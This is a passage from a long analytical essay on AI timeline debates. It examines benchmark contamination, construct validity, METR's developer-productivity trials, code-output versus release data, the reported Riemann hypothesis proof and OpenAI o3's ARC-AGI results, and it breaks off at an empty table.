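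Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which restated half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the restatements. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, but the evidence for this is weaker. The comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 was close to guessing, and training on restated problems from MBPP, a programming test, did improve results on another programming test. The researchers warn against treating their findings as debunking AI abilities.

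### How researchers detect it

One way to check for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8k in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions word for word, but this likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. The method works only if the two tests are equally difficult, and the new test can also enter training data once it is published.

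Testers can also use problems that appeared after a model's training ended. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on that year's mathematics contests and estimated that many had scored too high on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school contest, often by 10 to 20%. Some problems in new contests, mostly easy ones, had already appeared online in similar forms. Selecting problems by date is also becoming less useful. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the training data of some current models runs to mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of later tasks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the paper examined.

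An easier method is to alter existing questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. After a correction for difficulty, those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, whereas models trained only on legitimate practice data showed no advantage. The correction was essential because rewording one benchmark lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. The method also failed to detect models trained on the reworded questions, and only a comparison with newly generated questions revealed their contamination.

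Some alterations to benchmark problems change the answer as well as the wording. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of familiar school problems, and models lost more than half their performance. This suggests that the models were reciting memorized solutions, but they may also have treated the changes as typing errors. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems. The rate of logical errors rose by six percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and by about one point for GPT-4o, but fell slightly for two other small models.

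Researchers can also check for contamination by asking a model to complete test items from memory. If the model recites an answer, it has almost certainly seen it, though it may have been able to solve the problem without having seen it. Failure to recite an answer doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may still have learned something useful from an item it can't reproduce.

The last method is to keep the test private, which requires trust in whoever holds the problems. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the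 problems. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

### How many points it is worth

Estimates of how much contamination raises scores vary widely, partly because some methods assume the size of the effect instead of measuring it. *DCR* (2025), for example, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 59.5% to 38.0% by reducing the raw score by 36.1%, the estimated level of contamination. That would be right only if leakage accounted for 36.1% of the model's correct answers.

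Controlled training experiments give firmer evidence, but only for small models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the effect on the biggest current models could be greater.

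Contamination affects rankings less than scores. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on the reworded questions, no model moved more than three places. Contamination had raised most of their scores by similar amounts. However, these were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. A stable ranking also does not help a forecaster who relies on a fixed threshold, such as "90% on this test means human level".

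### SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, and faulty tests lowered them. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened out unclear and unfair tasks from a larger set. It soon became the standard measure of coding ability.

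In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes. One test required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned.

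The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's ID.

Contamination and unfair tests can reinforce each other, since a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the name that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report did not specify, and that came from a later version of the software.

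The faulty tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the faulty tasks, even if every task it failed was faulty. It may have memorized the solutions. But a strong model can also guess what a project's programmers would have called a function, and OpenAI had described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable without memorization.

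OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it. The audit established that leakage had occurred but did not estimate how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points to a possible motive for OpenAI, since a leaked test can make its competitors look better. Two other works came closer to estimating the amount of leakage.

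In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, mostly because of the renaming. For more than 65% of the tasks in a separate check, the models supplied details they had not yet been shown. Yet two of them solved fewer than half the tasks, so remembering something about a task was often not enough to solve it.

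The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. This control is weak because the model solved only 19 of those tasks. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic checked its own model for contamination. An automated auditor compared each of the model's fixes with the human one and flagged suspicious similarities in 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests. Removing those tasks narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead was 13 points. The auditor could miss cases where the model remembered where a bug was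 but wrote its own fix, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Even so, leakage would have to be several times larger than the auditor detected to account for the whole lead.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July 2026, after another audit found that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats this difference as a measure of score inflation. But Pro is the harder test, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes, so a model that had seen no leaked answers would also be expected to score lower on it.

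### Results on fresh and hidden problems

If contamination explained most of the progress in AI scores, models would do much worse on fresh questions, and scores on hidden tests would stop rising. The drops on GSM1k, AIME and the disguised SWE-bench projects partly support the first prediction. They are large enough to change the ranking of closely matched models but too small to explain several years of progress.

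Scores did not visibly fall on some new problems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs, and Anthropic counted the lowest mark. Two of the graders were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

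Anthropic also found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. When it changed 100 of the questions so that the answers were different, Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. The known leakage therefore contributed little to those scores. For another test, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic could not write enough comparable variants to measure the effect, so it left the result out.

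Scores on hidden tests have kept rising. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, although OpenAI's access to many of the problems makes this weaker evidence about its own models. Winning scores in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which also used hidden puzzles, rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. A leaked answer also could not explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026.

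A critic can reply that new Olympiad problems resemble old ones, so a model trained on thousands of old proofs has in effect practised for them. This may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that the answers leaked. A critic who makes it grants that the model can solve new problems of a familiar kind, and needs separate evidence that the ability goes no further.

### How the short-timeline camp can use it

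People with short timelines can accept that benchmark contamination is substantial. At the end of 2024, 421 forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. According to Epoch AI, some of them had expected fast progress on this benchmark because AI companies tune their models for it.

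Contamination does little to weaken forecasts extrapolated from public benchmarks if it inflates scores by a constant amount, because adding ten points to every year's scores doesn't change the rate of improvement. It would weaken them more if it were growing, as Spiesberger and colleagues suspect, because part of the upward trend would then not reflect real improvement. Forecasters should therefore check that the trend also appears on hidden benchmarks.

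Someone in the same camp who expects American companies to build AGI soon can also use contamination to explain the high scores of a Chinese model that appears to have caught up. DeepSeek's own report showed its V4 model competing with the best American models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found weaker results on some tests missing from that report, including a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, a non-public software test. CAISI estimated an overall gap of eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

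CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But leakage is only one explanation for the gap. DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model was strongest, or the additional tests may measure other skills. Showing that leakage was responsible would require comparing scores on old and new questions that test the same skill, as was done with GSM1k. Xiao and Cheng did find such a case in one Chinese model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, with a 16-point effect on GSM8K, but these cases were rare. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on both of their checks. Anyone who discounts DeepSeek's scores without comparing old and new questions should discount an American model's public scores in the same way.

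## Construct validity and the doubt that tests measure general ability

A benchmark may measure something other than the ability in its name, even if none of its questions leaked. A high score on a written exam about the rules of the road, for example, does not show that someone can drive. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure. Doubts about it are harder to settle than doubts about contamination, because researchers can search training data for leaked questions but have no agreed measure of general ability to compare a score with.

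### The idea in psychology

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how a psychologist could defend the claim that a test measures something like anxiety when no other measure of anxiety is fully trustworthy. They proposed deriving many predictions from the claim and checking them. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, their friends should rate them as tense, and test scores should have little to do with social class. Each prediction that comes true supports the claim, and varied predictions support it more than similar ones.

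On this view, psychologists validate a particular inference from a test, not the test itself. A high score on school arithmetic problems may justify the inference that a model can solve such problems without justifying the inference that it can reason.

When a prediction fails, psychologists face Duhem's problem. The test may not measure the construct, the theory about the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose among these explanations, but say that anyone who reinterprets the test must check the new interpretation against new data. If a writer who expects long timelines decides after a high score that a benchmark was always narrow, that writer has reinterpreted the test and needs new results to support the interpretation.

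Their remarks on coaching also apply to AI. A test still measures intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only their scores. Similarly, training a model on benchmark-like tasks undermines the benchmark only if the model doesn't also get better at related work.

### What benchmarks have in common

Many benchmark makers offer little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates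 or statistical tests to compare models.

Taking questions from convenient sources can also distort a benchmark. People who write problems for school contests that ban calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those problems may not predict how it handles larger numbers. The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses many of the tests that now matter most to the timelines debate. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't defend it.

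Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often the two reasoning tests did not. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

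Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other tests of bias.

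Tests that imitate paid work may measure something different from academic tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared four such tests, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, with eight others, using 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. A plain average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in scores on a left-out work test, and three factors predicted 81%.

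The shared factor is weaker evidence for short timelines than it seems. It shows that a model that beats its rivals on one test tends to beat them on others, but not that models improve at many things together. Suppose every model scored between 60% and 90% on eleven tests and between 1% and 3% on a twelfth, always in the same order. The rankings would agree perfectly, although no model could do the twelfth task. The shared factor may also be something other than general ability. In Zhu's data, it was closely associated with release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in an earlier set of scores appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

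All twelve tests could also share features that ordinary work lacks, such as a clear goal and a definite end. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the tests with ordinary work, not with one another.

### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known evidence of a gap between test scores and practical usefulness comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them time, but according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Coding scores were already rising quickly, so inferring from them that AI would speed up expert programmers would have been wrong for this group at that time.

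People with short timelines can reply that the models were old. If so, newer tools should help the same people more, and METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, provides some support for this. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

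METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The follow-up therefore supports the reply only weakly, but it also makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to later models.

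Another reply is that the tasks were unusual because the developers knew their projects extremely well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The study followed 802 developers at a software company and found gains in code repositories created since 2022 but hardly any in older ones. However, much of the world's software is old. If AI helps little with old code, that explains METR's first result but also limits what the newer successes show.

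The same company provides good evidence for a third reply, adoption lag. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. Output per developer rose by about 12% when people started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience, but it did not come close to double until April 2026. A measurement in the first month would have suggested that AI made little difference. Newer models also arrived during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the models from that of experience. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

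### More code, but few more releases

Counting code changes also raises a question of validity, because users want working software, not code changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three successive kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

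| Measure | Estimated output after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A forecaster would report a 180% gain when looking only at commits, but 30% when looking at releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code could not replace the effort at all.

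A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *L* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Raising output further requires more human effort or a machine that can replace it.

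The short-timeline camp can therefore say that these figures describe organisations rather than what models can do, and that an AI able to review and release software would remove the bottleneck. The long-timeline camp can answer that nobody has built such an AI, and that Narayanan predicted the problem when he said humans would keep the work between tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more changes than human review within months of the target being set, yet the share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise. So at least some of the bottleneck may come from habit. But human reviewers were also approving more changes without comment, and a stable reversal rate doesn't show that the software improved.

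Demirer and colleagues looked for benefits to users in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that writing more code would not by itself produce better software. The result is not decisive, because people may need longer to discover new apps, and the data exclude software that companies build for themselves.

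### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The largest reported gap concerns time horizons, which many short-timeline forecasts rely on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The time horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high by either company's data.

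Naam also estimated from benchmarks that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam calculated the benchmark figures by converting a combined index of scores into METR-style horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Naam acknowledges this objection and lists two others. Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which outsiders can't check because the company redacted so much of METR's report. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible.

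Impossible tasks matter more at a high success threshold. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of the rest to reach 50%. If impossible tasks were the main cause of the gap, it should be much smaller at 50% success. The short-timeline camp could test its reply this way with the companies' data.

A constant gap would delay a forecast without overturning it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag benchmarks by about 20 months. That would move a 2028 forecast to around 2030. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, which would be a more serious problem for the short-timeline camp, though four months of data from one company is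 too little to establish a trend.

Workplace data isn't the final authority in these comparisons. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first trusted the Binet intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' judgments, but later trusted it over a teacher who disagreed. Workplace measures also have faults. Developers in METR's study had trouble recording their time while running several agents, and a count of pull requests is a poor measure of their value. If benchmarks and workplace data disagree, researchers have to find out why before deciding which to believe.

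### The Riemann hypothesis and answers that a program can check

Naam suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because testers need to mark the answers mechanically. Many people who expect long timelines make a stronger claim, that AI succeeds mainly where a program can check the answer. A checker lets developers reward a model for correct work millions of times during training, and lets the model discard its failed attempts after training. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because Lean can verify every step of a proof.

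The most impressive success of this kind is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random, within a known margin of error. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code long. Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, drew very different conclusions from it.

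Marcus credited much of the result to Levent Alpöge's guidance and to mathematicians' tools for checking proofs. Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports part of this. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and contributed ideas that astonished him. As an Anthropic employee, he has a reason to praise Claude, though he also had a reason to claim more credit for himself.

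Guidance is a weaker explanation for the wider run of results. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to open mathematical questions in October. It's unlikely that each took months of an expert's time, although most were presumably much easier than the Riemann hypothesis. The fact that the answers can be checked explains these successes better than guidance does.

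Yudkowsky bases his reading on the fact that people had named the problem in advance. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that for three decades it was the mathematical result people most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sceptic could ask whether earlier proofs only showed AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that objection is harder to make about a problem others had already chosen.

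Because the problem was named in advance, critics can't object that it was picked from among mathematical problems after an AI had solved it. But this doesn't show that success in mathematics indicates general ability, since the people who chose the problem as a warning sign chose one with a checkable answer. They also assumed, as an auxiliary hypothesis, that no AI could solve it without being dangerously capable in other ways.

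The timing is better evidence for the short-timeline camp. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them had probably not updated their forecasts recently, but the proof still came years earlier than most people expected. Marcus deserves credit for predicting the direction of progress in 2024, but little for its speed, because his prediction about mathematics would have fitted a proof in 2035 just as well.

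Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which is close to Marcus's explanation, but the two disagree about how much that category includes. Yudkowsky includes AI research, so he thinks AI could use these methods to improve itself.

A program can check some parts of AI research, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate or makes it run faster. It can't easily determine which question is worth a year's work, or whether a new evaluation measures anything useful. That would explain how METR could find the AI-designed evaluations useless, as Marcus would expect, in the same month that it estimated a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, as Yudkowsky would expect.

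This is a problem for long timelines even if the auxiliary hypothesis is correct. If automating only the checkable work makes AI research much faster, researchers may find methods for the remaining work sooner. To defend the core claim, proponents of long timelines have to assume that human judgment will keep limiting the pace of research, as human reviewers limited the number of software releases.

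### What the claim about checkable answers forbids

Both camps accept that AI does better where a program can check the answer, but this claim rules out very little. The stronger claim that AI will reach human level only where a program can check the answer rules out much more, including human-level work in designing evaluations, choosing research projects or managing people through a long project whose goals change. Models already do some useful work of these kinds, so the stronger claim also needs to specify a level of performance and a date.

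It also needs a definition of "checkable" that doesn't depend on what AI has already done. For example, a task could count as checkable if a program that existed before the test could mark the answers without anyone's judgment. Otherwise a critic could call a task uncheckable until a model succeeds at it, then point out that someone must have checked the answer to call it a success.

The available evidence fits a difference of degree better than a sharp boundary. In Zhu's data, GDPval uses an Elo rating, a scale built from head-to-head comparisons, and models' ratings still correlated closely with their other scores. That would be surprising if progress had been confined to tests with fixed answers. But the ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how close any model is to a skilled person. Desai and colleagues found that tests in which a language model graded free-form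 answers tended to form a group of their own. Such a grader may reward a confident style as well as good work.

Critics can also change the description of a task after AI completes it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs that people can understand and share, and that the new AI proofs aren't like this. This is a reasonable view about the purpose of mathematics, and Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves. But it would be a poor reason to discount the proof as evidence of AI's ability, because before November the open question was whether the hypothesis was true. Anyone who discounts the proof for this reason should predict that AI will also fail to explain it to mathematicians, and accept the result if AI succeeds.

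A long-timeline writer could make the main claim testable by predicting, for example, that METR's staff will not have found any AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2028. If models did produce useful ones before then, the writer could not fairly reply that designing evaluations had turned out to be a narrow skill. The short-timeline camp similarly needs to say which generation of models should have good judgment. Otherwise it can excuse poor judgment in every generation by saying the models were too old.

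## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and the objection from heavy computation

In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which the company's GPT-4o had scored 5%. Some people took this as a sign that AGI was getting close. Others said that OpenAI had achieved the score by using a lot of computing power, that it had trained the model on the format, or that the puzzles were too narrow to matter. Nearly two years of later results make it possible to check what these explanations implied.

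### The puzzles and why Chollet built them

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by mirroring it or recolouring certain cells. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within two attempts. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The rules rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper from the organisers.

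The computer scientist François Chollet built the puzzles because he thought other tests measured skill at particular tasks rather than intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. For that reason every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden.

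Progress was slow at first. The winning entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The best eligible entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%.

### What OpenAI ran

The main source for the o3 result is ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tested a preview version of o3 on 100 "semi-private" tasks. It doesn't publish these tasks, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. The two runs differed in the number of samples, or complete attempts, per task.

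| | Low-compute run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Latest cost estimate per task | $26 | $4,560 |

According to ARC Prize, the high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation as the low-compute run. Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs. The model therefore made about 171 times as many attempts in the high-compute run, but did not reason for longer on each one.

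Those extra attempts added 12 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The objection that OpenAI got the score by brute repetition therefore applies to a small part of it. But even the run with fewer attempts used about 335,000 tokens on a puzzle that takes a person half a minute.

The dollar figures have changed several times because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reported early estimates of $20 and $3,460 a task. In March 2025 ARC Prize began using the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop called that a closer comparison, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives $200 and $20,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the lower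 price of o3-pro, which produced the figures in the table. The amount of computation did not change, so the token counts are a better guide to it than the prices.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the result.

### How more computation can raise a score

A model can use test-time compute in four main ways.

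1. **Long reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it notice a mistake and go back. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.
2. **Many samples.** Software sends the model the same puzzle again. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
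3. **Voting.** The software returns the answer that appears most often.
4. **Search.** A second model scores unfinished lines of reasoning, and the system drops the weak ones and extends the strong ones, much as a chess program explores moves.

The o3 preview used the first two. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell understood it to use voting as well, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the day after the announcement. Researchers disagree about whether it used search. Chollet guessed that it did, and thought search explained why a single task could take tens of millions of tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought o3 could be just one language model writing its text from start to finish. Separate attempts would explain the token count without search, since 1,024 attempts of 56,000 tokens each come to 57 million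 tokens per task.

Repetition helps because even an unlikely success becomes likely over many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 6 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
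|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 26% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024. But about 1,014 of its answers will be wrong, so some method is needed to pick out the right ones.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this problem by having a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt school and contest mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the system had to choose one answer, by voting or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Software can recognise a success when the task is a computer-checked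 proof or a program that comes with tests, so extra attempts directly raise the score. However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that tests which wrongly pass bad programs limit what repeated attempts can achieve.

Voting works only when the right answer is the model's favourite. Suppose 20% of attempts give the right answer, 30% agree on one wrong answer, and the rest are all different. After 1,024 attempts, about 205 are right and 307 share the same mistake, so the vote goes to the mistake. More attempts make that outcome more certain. (ARC-AGI accepts two answers, which would save a right answer in second place but not one in third.)

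The formula also overstates the benefit when some problems are much harder than others, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. If a model has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 attempts will produce a right answer to 99.5% of them. If it has a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, its average is still 10%, but 50 attempts will produce a right answer to only half of them.

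ARC-AGI puzzles fall between mathematical proofs, which can be checked conclusively, and questions whose answers cannot be checked. A solver can test a proposed rule on the example pairs and reject it if it fails, but a wrong rule may still fit all the examples. As Chollet noted, o3 stated its rules in words rather than as programs, so it could not simply run them on the examples.

Computing power explains o3's results only in a limited sense. Even a ten-by-ten grid has 10^100 possible colourings, so o3 could not have found its answers by blind guessing. If it chose by voting, the right answer must have been among those it produced most often on most of the tasks. More computation made that tendency clearer, but the model had to have it already. Chollet made a similar point when he wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation.

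### Five readings of the score

Commentators mostly accepted the numbers but disagreed about which auxiliary hypothesis connected them to AGI. Lambert gave an optimistic reading in *OpenAI's o3*, published on Interconnects in December 2024.

| Reading | Core claim | Auxiliary | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
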